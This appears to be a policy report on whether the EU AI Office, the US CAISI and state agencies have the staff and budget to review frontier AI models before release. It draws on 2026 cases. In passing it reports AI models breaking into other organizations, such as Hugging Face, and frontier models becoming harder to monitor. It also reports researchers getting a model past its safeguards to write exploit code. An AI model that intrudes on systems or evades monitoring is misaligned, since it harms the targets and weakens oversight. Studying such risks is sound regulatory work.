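Corrective measures shift the work to lawyers. Before ordering a developer to restrict a model, the Office may hold another structured dialogue, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The draft rules also give developers what CMS calls "tightly structured defence rights". Negotiating a settlement could use up a 30-day window, though one may well be the best outcome for a model with a repairable fault. The draft would let the Commission take interim measures before it reaches a final decision, which looks more useful to a regulator with a deadline.

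The two units have duties besides frontier models. Since August 2026 the Office has enforced rules on labelling and banned uses for AI systems whose supplier also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It also runs separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The workload will rise again in August 2027, when the grace period for older general-purpose models generally ends, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The new recruits may spend much of their time on this work.

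### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office. Virkkunen confirmed that the requests had gone out in Euractiv's interview *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The other date in circulation, 29 August, is therefore wrong and probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

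*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Less of this work concerned dangerous models than the number suggests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security. Others did not, because the Office had already been talking to them closely for months.

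The safety questions covered much of what a paper review would need. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. Mätzler adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which include evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

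The Act requires every such request to set a deadline, but the news reports from August and September do not give one. According to Euractiv, the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request. Two rounds of requests would fit poorly into a 30-day window. Under a notify-and-wait regime, the developer would have a stronger reason to answer promptly, provided the window did not start, or was paused, until it answered.

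A 90-day window that opened on 24 August would have closed on 22 November. The Commission was still gathering information at about that time. Uuk reported on 24 November that it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organizations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter reported the same week, signed by two MEPs, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

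This is weak evidence of how fast the Office could work under pressure, because it had no obligation to finish by November and was dealing with dozens of companies at once. But the Office spent those three months asking questions, and a regulator reviewing a notice would have had to reach a decision in that time.

### How many staff would be enough

Critics in Parliament have complained about staffing since before the rules applied. In a December 2024 article that European Business Review reprinted, Voss wrote that the regulation and safety units should have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. Voss argued that most of them should work on the most advanced models, because the Office needs experts in every systemic risk as well as in law and the market. In July 2026, the two units had just over a third of that number.

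The think tank Pour Demain later proposed a lower figure, at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but does not give the calculation, so readers cannot tell how many models Pour Demain expected the Office to examine each year, or how thoroughly. The estimate also predates any rule with a review window. It therefore shows how far the Office falls short of what one informed group thinks ordinary enforcement requires, and a fixed deadline would probably increase the number of staff needed.

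The size of the gap depends on which staff count as supervisors of general-purpose models. If everyone in the safety and regulation units counts, the Office has 72 of the 160 people and would have about 110 after the planned hiring. If only the safety unit counts, it has 38.

The Commission's experience with online platforms suggests that such numbers are realistic. It aimed to have the equivalent of 202 full-time staff enforcing the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025 (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*). Christoph notes that the platform team could also draw on years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office has far fewer enforcement staff, although its first requests alone went to more than 30 companies and did not cover every developer.

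Other MEPs have criticized how the Office uses its staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models at all.

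Virkkunen answered Müller by citing the headcount, the safety unit's technical skills and the support available from ENISA, and pointed out that compliance with requests for information and access would become mandatory in August. Compulsory access removes a serious obstacle to testing, but the Office still needs more people to do the tests, as the Commission conceded by asking for 38 more enforcement staff. Given the staff numbers, Touzet advised the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

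### What the Office could do in 30 and 90 days

If the Office assigned half of the safety unit to reviews, about 19 people would be available, at least ten of them probably technical staff. The rest would continue to handle dialogues, requests and complaints. Assigning half the unit is a generous assumption for an ordinary month, but reasonable for a month with an alarming model.

In a 30-day window with ten days set aside for the decision, this group could review the documents for three or four notices. Or it could review one notice and test that model for cyberattack risks and weak safeguards, if the developer provided working access on the first day. It could not also test the model thoroughly for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks unless outside evaluators were already under contract. If three developers filed in the same week, the Office would have to choose one model to test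 and rely on documents for the other two.

The Office would have some warning before a model's release. According to the European Commission, the duty to notify already applies during development, which can be well before release. The Office could use that time to arrange access, line up experts from the scientific panel and read earlier reports on the developer's models. This preparation could save a week or more of a short review window, but it wouldn't help with a last-minute change to the safeguards.

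A 90-day window contains about 64 working days. Setting aside the same time for the decision would leave the group about 57, enough to test two models in turn for 20 days each, with three weeks left for repeat tests. Outside evaluators would have time to cover biology and loss of control, especially if the Office had chosen them in advance. The group could test about eight models a year at this rate, if the notices arrived evenly and the same people did little else. If a third notice arrived in the same quarter, the Office would review the documents without testing the model, unless it moved more staff from its other enforcement work.

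## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: staff, budget and expertise

CAISI has less money than the EU AI Office, and its whole staff is probably about the size of the Office's safety unit. Its funding for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was about $15 million, enough for roughly 30 people. The staff have a strong technical reputation and already test unreleased models when developers agree. But a third of that funding came from a loan that ended with the fiscal year, and by November the center had gone four months without a permanent head.

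### The budget

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. The budget agreement, as quoted by the tracking site Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million and the center "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have spent less on CAISI without breaking the agreement. House members (2026) also cite the $10 million figure in a letter asking for more money in 2027.

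The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless Congress or NIST replaced the money, CAISI began fiscal 2027 with about a third less than the year before.

The administration has requested $28 million for the center for 2027, up from a base of $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026). IFP gives the request as $27 million, but Gates runs NIST's budget office, so $28 million is probably right. The increase would pay for more testing of commercial models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for more analysis of Chinese models. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out.

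The House bill for 2027 would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million. That is close to the administration's request but, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. CAISI's increase could fit within that total if other NIST programs shrank. The June slides show no separate House figure for the center, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, which suggests that the center had not received an increase by then.

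NIST could move money to CAISI without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could lend staff or pay CAISI for evaluations. IFP considers such support from other agencies too piecemeal to sustain even a small center, but borrowed staff could help when several notices arrive in the same month.

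### How many people work there

NIST's careers page describes CAISI's six teams but doesn't give a headcount, so the best figure is an estimate from the budget. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which covers a salary of $195,200 (the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington), benefits and the internal costs of employing someone. IFP adds 10 percent for other overhead, then adds 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent of it for computing power. This brings the cost to about $454,000 per employee, so $15 million pays for 33 people.

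This estimate is uncertain. The $10 million appropriation would pay for only 22 people at the same rate. If the average employee cost $250,000 instead of $350,000, the full $15 million would pay for 46. Guest researchers and staff on loan may not appear in CAISI's budget. The known funding is consistent with a headcount between 20 and 45.

If 33 people were spread evenly over six teams, each team would have five or six. One team manages partnerships and standards, and another mostly studies how AI performs in everyday use. The other four teams test models for cyber abilities, chemical and biological risks, security flaws and general capability, so perhaps 20 people could review a notice. If two developers filed in the same week, the same five or six chemistry and biology specialists would have to examine both models.

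In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join CAISI as employees or guest researchers. By the end of September 2026, CAISI had stopped hiring for all teams. The loan ended at the same time, which may be why, though NIST gives no reason. Even with money to hire, CAISI can employ only US citizens, and they must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office helps it recruit from nearby AI companies.

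### What $26 million or $84 million would buy

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI, using interviews with people at evaluation organizations and comparisons with staffing at similar bodies. The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and keep a small team for international work. The equipped version would cost $84 million a year. It could carry out all the center's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, test more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies.

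An earlier paper from around mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The estimated cost is $155 million to $275 million to set up the center, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run it.

| Budget | Amount per year | People it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation without the loan | $10 million | About 22 |
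| 2026 appropriation with the loan | $15 million | About 33 |
| Limited center (IFP) | $26 million | About 57 |
| 2027 request (Gates and Szakal) | $28 million | About 62 |
| Equipped center (IFP) | $84 million | About 185 |
| Enlarged center (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff |

The first five staff numbers are each budget divided by IFP's cost per employee, and the last is the Federation's own. The two proposals' budgets overlap, but the Federation would spend roughly twice as much for each technical employee as IFP would for each member of staff. The Federation's center would also give the president emergency assessments, fund safety research and run its own computers in a facility built to keep out foreign intelligence services. Testers could hold a copy of a model's weights there with little risk of theft, but the facility would take years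 to plan and build, so more money in 2027 would not produce one in time for the first notices.

Only a minority of the 185 employees in IFP's equipped center would run tests. IFP allots $13.7 million for staff who monitor the field and run evaluations, which would cover about 39 people at $350,000 each. Another $24.6 million, enough for about 70 people, would go to building tests and writing standards. IFP expects some of the people building tests to move to running them once the first set is ready, but the center would still have far fewer than 185 reviewers.

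The 8 percent for computing may also be too low. It comes to about $1 million of the current $15 million, or $5.7 million in the equipped version. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a corporate network. They gave it ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Repeating a test of that size for several models, with different tools and prompts each time, could soon use up a small budget.

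### The British comparison

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding, for a total of $15 million, while ABC News uses the $10 million without it. Both amounts match the American budget documents, and both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. With the loan over, one-eighth is the better figure for fiscal 2027 unless Congress provides more money.

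The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of the British institute's. That ratio seems to be based on the £100 million (about $125 million) in initial funding from the British government. Initial funding is a poor guide to annual spending, so the ratio probably exaggerates the gap.

The staff ratio is less certain, because Transformer does not give a headcount for either body. If CAISI has 33 people, UK AISI would have more than 100. With six times the money and a little over three times the staff, UK AISI would spend nearly twice as much per employee. The extra money could go towards higher pay, more computing power or more outside contracts, all of which would help a regulator meet a deadline.

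IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. This is a weak argument for a larger CAISI, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The $84 million estimate is more persuasive because it is based on the center's tasks, and it happens to be close to what Britain spends.

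### Bills to fund the center and write it into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI, and no statute sets out its duties. Two proposals in the House of Representatives would change that.

The more ambitious one is the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, move the center out of NIST and have it license outside auditors. Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Transformer reported around the start of July that the two sponsors had not introduced the bill. Because most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws, the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

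The AI Security and Innovation Act has got further, and the House Science Committee worked through its text in the last week of June. The bill would write the center's current role into law, authorize $20 million and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The $20 million would pay for about 44 people at IFP's cost per employee, and is less than the administration has requested for 2027.

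Neither proposal had become law when Transformer reported on them. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress. Even if a bill of this kind passed, it would only permit spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

A third bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, but expects the center's core work to keep depending on Congress. That division would be wise under a notify-and-wait regime, because a reviewer that took money from AI developers would have a conflict of interest.

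### Three directors in four months

The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. The next director, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, left in July. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reports that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then became acting head. ABC News found that he was still acting head in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has a budget of more than $1 billion, so any objection that needed his approval would compete with a lot of other work.

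Burns's removal may also make it harder for CAISI to recruit. Most of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a candidate from Anthropic now has reason to doubt that a job at CAISI would last.

Since the autumn, it has also become less clear who directs the staff. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been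 asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still formally reports to NIST's director.

Supporters of the move say it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Critics fear that political appointees could weaken or suppress findings to please the industry. Direct access to the White House could speed up a decision in a review with a deadline, provided everyone knew who had the authority to make it. The move would not add testers. Kratsios's office had an estimated 33 positions and a budget of $8 million in 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026). If CAISI has about 30 people, it would also lose roughly a tenth of its staff in the move, all of them senior.

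### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented the president's 2 June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of the month, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued in his letter that outside researchers and American companies learn from the results (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Members of Congress raised the matter again in August.

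The pause was narrower than some accounts suggest. ABC News says the center has stopped publishing its research, but NIST has since released assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It has also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. But its list of publications shows no new assessment since June of American models, which most notices would concern.

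Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well CAISI reviews models. Other testers cannot find mistakes in an unpublished report, and Congress cannot see how many models the center examined or what it left out. Publishing may also help with hiring, since researchers build their reputations on published work. Still, some results are too dangerous to release, and a regulator can finish a review on time without publishing its findings.

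### What other agencies add

The president's June order gives the main role in cyber testing to agencies with access to classified information. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can attack computer systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says their assessments may build on tests CAISI has already run.

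The NSA knows how real attackers work and has far more resources for cybersecurity than CAISI. It could judge whether a flaw that a model found would matter against a foreign government's systems, which can't be learned from a public benchmark. Budd argues for combining that knowledge with CAISI's relationships with the AI companies. But the order's classified process covers only cyber abilities, so CAISI would still have the same small team for biology and chemistry.

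The center can turn to other departments for help with those subjects. IFP expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help build tests that need specialists in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI also leads a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone With DOD, DOE, and NIH* (2026), a short brief from Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the task force had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, including the Defense and Energy Departments, and credits the number to NIST. It is hard to tell from the number of agencies how many people each would release at short notice.

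Other agencies may also lack access to the models. CISA, which protects the country's critical infrastructure, still could not use Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. And partnerships can add to CAISI's workload. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, the center helps evaluate AI that federal offices might buy.

### Talent and influence

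The best argument that CAISI can manage with a small staff is the quality of its people. Transformer reports that the center is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. The Federation of American Scientists says the center's evaluations have been consistently rigorous despite low funding and have earned it credibility with companies and officials. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

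Good testers also save time. An expert who has examined earlier versions of a model knows which tests are likely to reveal something new and can tell a weak result from a broken test. A small team can also share the work, as CAISI did with UK AISI on Kimi K3. The two institutes published preliminary results a week after the model's release. They found that the model could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network but fell well short of the best American models. The assessment covered only cyber risks, and the way the developer hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The testers' skill helped the institutes get a useful answer quickly, but a complete review would have needed more tests and more people.

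Transformer's main criticism is that the center's findings have had little effect. CAISI played only a marginal part when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It appears to have run its own tests days before the Anthropic models went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on their technical abilities, but presidential advisers and business leaders seem to have had much more influence on the outcome. No law requires the government or the companies to act on the center's findings.

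The documents that developers published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI finds more flaws, but the developers decide what to include, and CAISI may have reported flaws in private or in classified settings. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no power to block a release, but it has better connections inside its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks.

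CAISI lacks influence more because it lacks authority than because it lacks ability, so hiring more testers would not solve the problem. A notify-and-wait law could solve part of it by requiring the official who decides on each notice to consider CAISI's findings and give written reasons for rejecting them. At present, CAISI can choose to run only the cyber tests on a model, or not to test it at all. Its small staff would matter most in handling notices under the new law, because it could not turn them away.

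## How long US pre-release reviews took in 2026

In June and July 2026 the US government restricted two of the most capable AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 for 18 days and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13, while officials and CAISI's testers examined them. Both periods would fit inside a 30-day window. These cases are the closest the United States has come to a trial of such a window, although no law set a deadline and Fable 5 was already on sale when its restrictions began. An unknown share of the time went to negotiation and repairs rather than testing.

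### What the June order allows

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". These are models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have passed a classified threshold for hacking ability.

News reports, such as Forlini's *‘Baffling’* (2026), often describe the access period as 30 days before public release. Under the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government instead gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway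 and colleagues), gives the sequence as government access, then a limited release to partners, then a broader release.

The 30 days are therefore only the middle of three stages. The government first has to test the model to find out whether it passes the threshold, and after the 30 days the partners use it for a while. Neither of those stages has a time limit, so a model could spend two months with the government and its partners before public release and the developer would still comply with the order. A developer could also comply by handing over its model only three days before the partners got it, because 30 days is a maximum.

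An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review window. Trump rejected it on 21 May and cancelled the signing ceremony, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but The Washington Times (2026) calls it voluntary, so it is unclear whether the administration also dropped a mandatory requirement when it cut the window to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks. It adds that the order relies on existing funds and leaves the agencies' technical roles unclear.

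The order has no procedure for objecting to a release. But its disclaimer of mandatory preclearance covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the agencies' other legal powers. The government used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

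Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This testing was the real pre-release review, but its length is unknown because Anthropic does not say when the government started or how many of the hours were the government's.

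At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government issued it under export controls, which limit the supply of technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later tested at least eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and outsiders have no CAISI report to compare it with because the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

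Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

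Nobody had set a date for the fix or for the end of the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and the controls would then end, according to InfoQ (2026). The controls could therefore have lasted as long as the fix took.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI's review began before Anthropic's was over. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. According to Stan, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

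The preview started on 26 June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which does not date the meeting. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had cleared a general release, and the models went on sale on 9 July.

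The clearance came 11 days into the preview. That is seven working days, excluding weekends and the Independence Day holiday, and half the time CAISI spent on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. CAISI may have started testing before the preview. It could also draw on OpenAI's own work, including more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for ways around the safeguards. If each hour cost $1.50, that search alone would have cost roughly what CAISI can spend on computing in a year.

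| Date in 2026 | Model | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Anthropic releases both | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Export controls begin; Anthropic suspends both | Anthropic |
| 24 June | GPT-5.6 | Altman tells staff of the government's request | Stan |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some American organizations regain access | Anthropic |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Limited preview begins | OpenAI |
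| 30 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Export controls end | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | General access returns | Anthropic |
| 7 July | GPT-5.6 | Source reports clearance for general release | Axios |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | General release | Axios |

### Testing time and deciding time

A review window must cover both the time to test the model and the time for officials to decide what to do about the results. The dates for 2026 give only the total. Axios attributes the clearance of GPT-5.6 to "additional testing and meetings" but doesn't say how many of the 11 days each took.

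More is known about how the time was spent in Anthropic's case. The technical dispute was over the narrow question of whether the Amazon technique got anything out of Fable 5 that other models would not also provide. Testers could answer that by giving other models the same task, and Anthropic said it had checked this on the evening the directive arrived. Most of the following 18 days probably went to building and testing the new classifier and negotiating. A notify-and-wait rule might stop the clock while a developer makes repairs.

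By contrast, officials decided to restrict the models within three days of their release. They could move that fast partly because they did not explain the decision in their letter. A regulator whose objection could end up in court would have to explain it, so the earlier estimate of ten days for a decision still looks reasonable.

The cases also overlapped. In the last days of June, CAISI had to test both Fable 5's new safeguards and GPT-5.6, and it was probably working on GLM-5.2 as well, since it completed that assessment on 8 July. With perhaps 20 people able to review a model, CAISI completed all three by limiting the work on at least one, GLM-5.2. What it left out of its tests of the two American models is not public.

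### Who decided, and what CAISI's tests changed

The Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

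CAISI's early tests did not prevent the controls, but its later tests of the new classifier may have mattered more. Officials had shut down a product over a security flaw, and these tests gave them the basis they needed for saying the flaw was gone.

The request to hold back GPT-5.6 came out of OpenAI's talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, according to Stan. Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios head those offices. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department approved the wider release. CAISI tested the model but has not published its findings, so it is impossible to tell whether a bad result would have held the model back.

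Officials disagree about whether the government gave permission for releases. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). About a week later, a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

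Legally, both statements can be true, because Anthropic was under a binding directive and OpenAI had agreed to a request. But OpenAI received its request while its main rival's best models were still off the market, so it would have had good reason to treat the request as an order. Quartz (2026) notes that the government's list of approved customers went beyond the voluntary scheme in the June order. Concern about the model also extended to its abilities in biology, although the order's tests cover only hacking.

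### Releases after July

Developers other than these two may also send models for review. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Forlini reports this but does not give the length of the review.

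OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities as critical. SiliconANGLE reports that those abilities delayed the release by several weeks. OpenAI chose the delay to allow more safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which does not mention a government review. The delay therefore suggests how long a developer may want for a dangerous model, but it can't be counted as government review time.

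### What the unpublished framework leaves unknown

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to write the detailed rules for early access. They met the deadline, and the White House went over the rules with companies on 4 August but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially relying on memory. Sources told Axios that they still did not know how the framework defined the models it covered (one summed up the definition as "you know what I mean"), how to approach the government or who would review a model.

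Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, since models learn from public ones. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies only the tests and the threshold, leaving the rest unclassified. An official replied that the government did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified.

Several of the missing details would determine whether a review could finish on time. The order does not specify whether the 30 days start when the developer gets in touch or when testers have a working model. It also does not specify what happens if the developer changes the safeguards partway through or the government asks for more time. The framework may settle all of this. Because the threshold is secret, nobody outside the process can estimate how many models a year would exceed it, so it is hard to work out how many reviewers the government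 needs.

Semafor reported before the August meeting that the framework would probably closely match the evaluations already under way. If it does, the June and July cases give a reasonable idea of what it will contain.

Companies that were not at the meeting may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the White House largely left out developers of open-source models. Early review matters most for those models, because a developer cannot take back a model once others have downloaded it.

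The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because no one can currently assess whether an organization qualifies. It is also unclear whether foreign governments could be partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

### Could the government work this fast again?

The administration treated the Anthropic case as a success. Wiles wrote that government and industry had "worked together in a way we have never seen before". The dates give some evidence that quick review is possible. CAISI tested repaired safeguards and a new flagship model within a few weeks, and both companies released their products. Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as computing power and staff to work beside the evaluators, which could help future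 reviews.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June directive did not meet that standard. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Both companies lose money when a release is late, which is a reason to discount their objections to delay somewhat. Their complaint about unpredictability is stronger, because the review dates support it and neither company had a published standard to meet or a deadline for the review. Bove (2026) calls the settlement with Anthropic a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

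The speed also depended on conditions that a regular system would not have. Fable 5 was off the market, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to assign its best engineers to the problem, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington for as long as CAISI had questions. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff followed the Anthropic case personally, but they would not give routine notices the same attention.

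## State agencies in California and New York

Neither California nor New York could have held back Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 under its own frontier AI law, because neither law lets an official delay a release. New York is closer than California to having a reviewing body. It has created an office for frontier AI, can charge developers for the office's running costs, and has helped fund a research center that will test frontier models. But the office did not announce its first full-time hire, a lawyer, until September 2026.

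### What developers file

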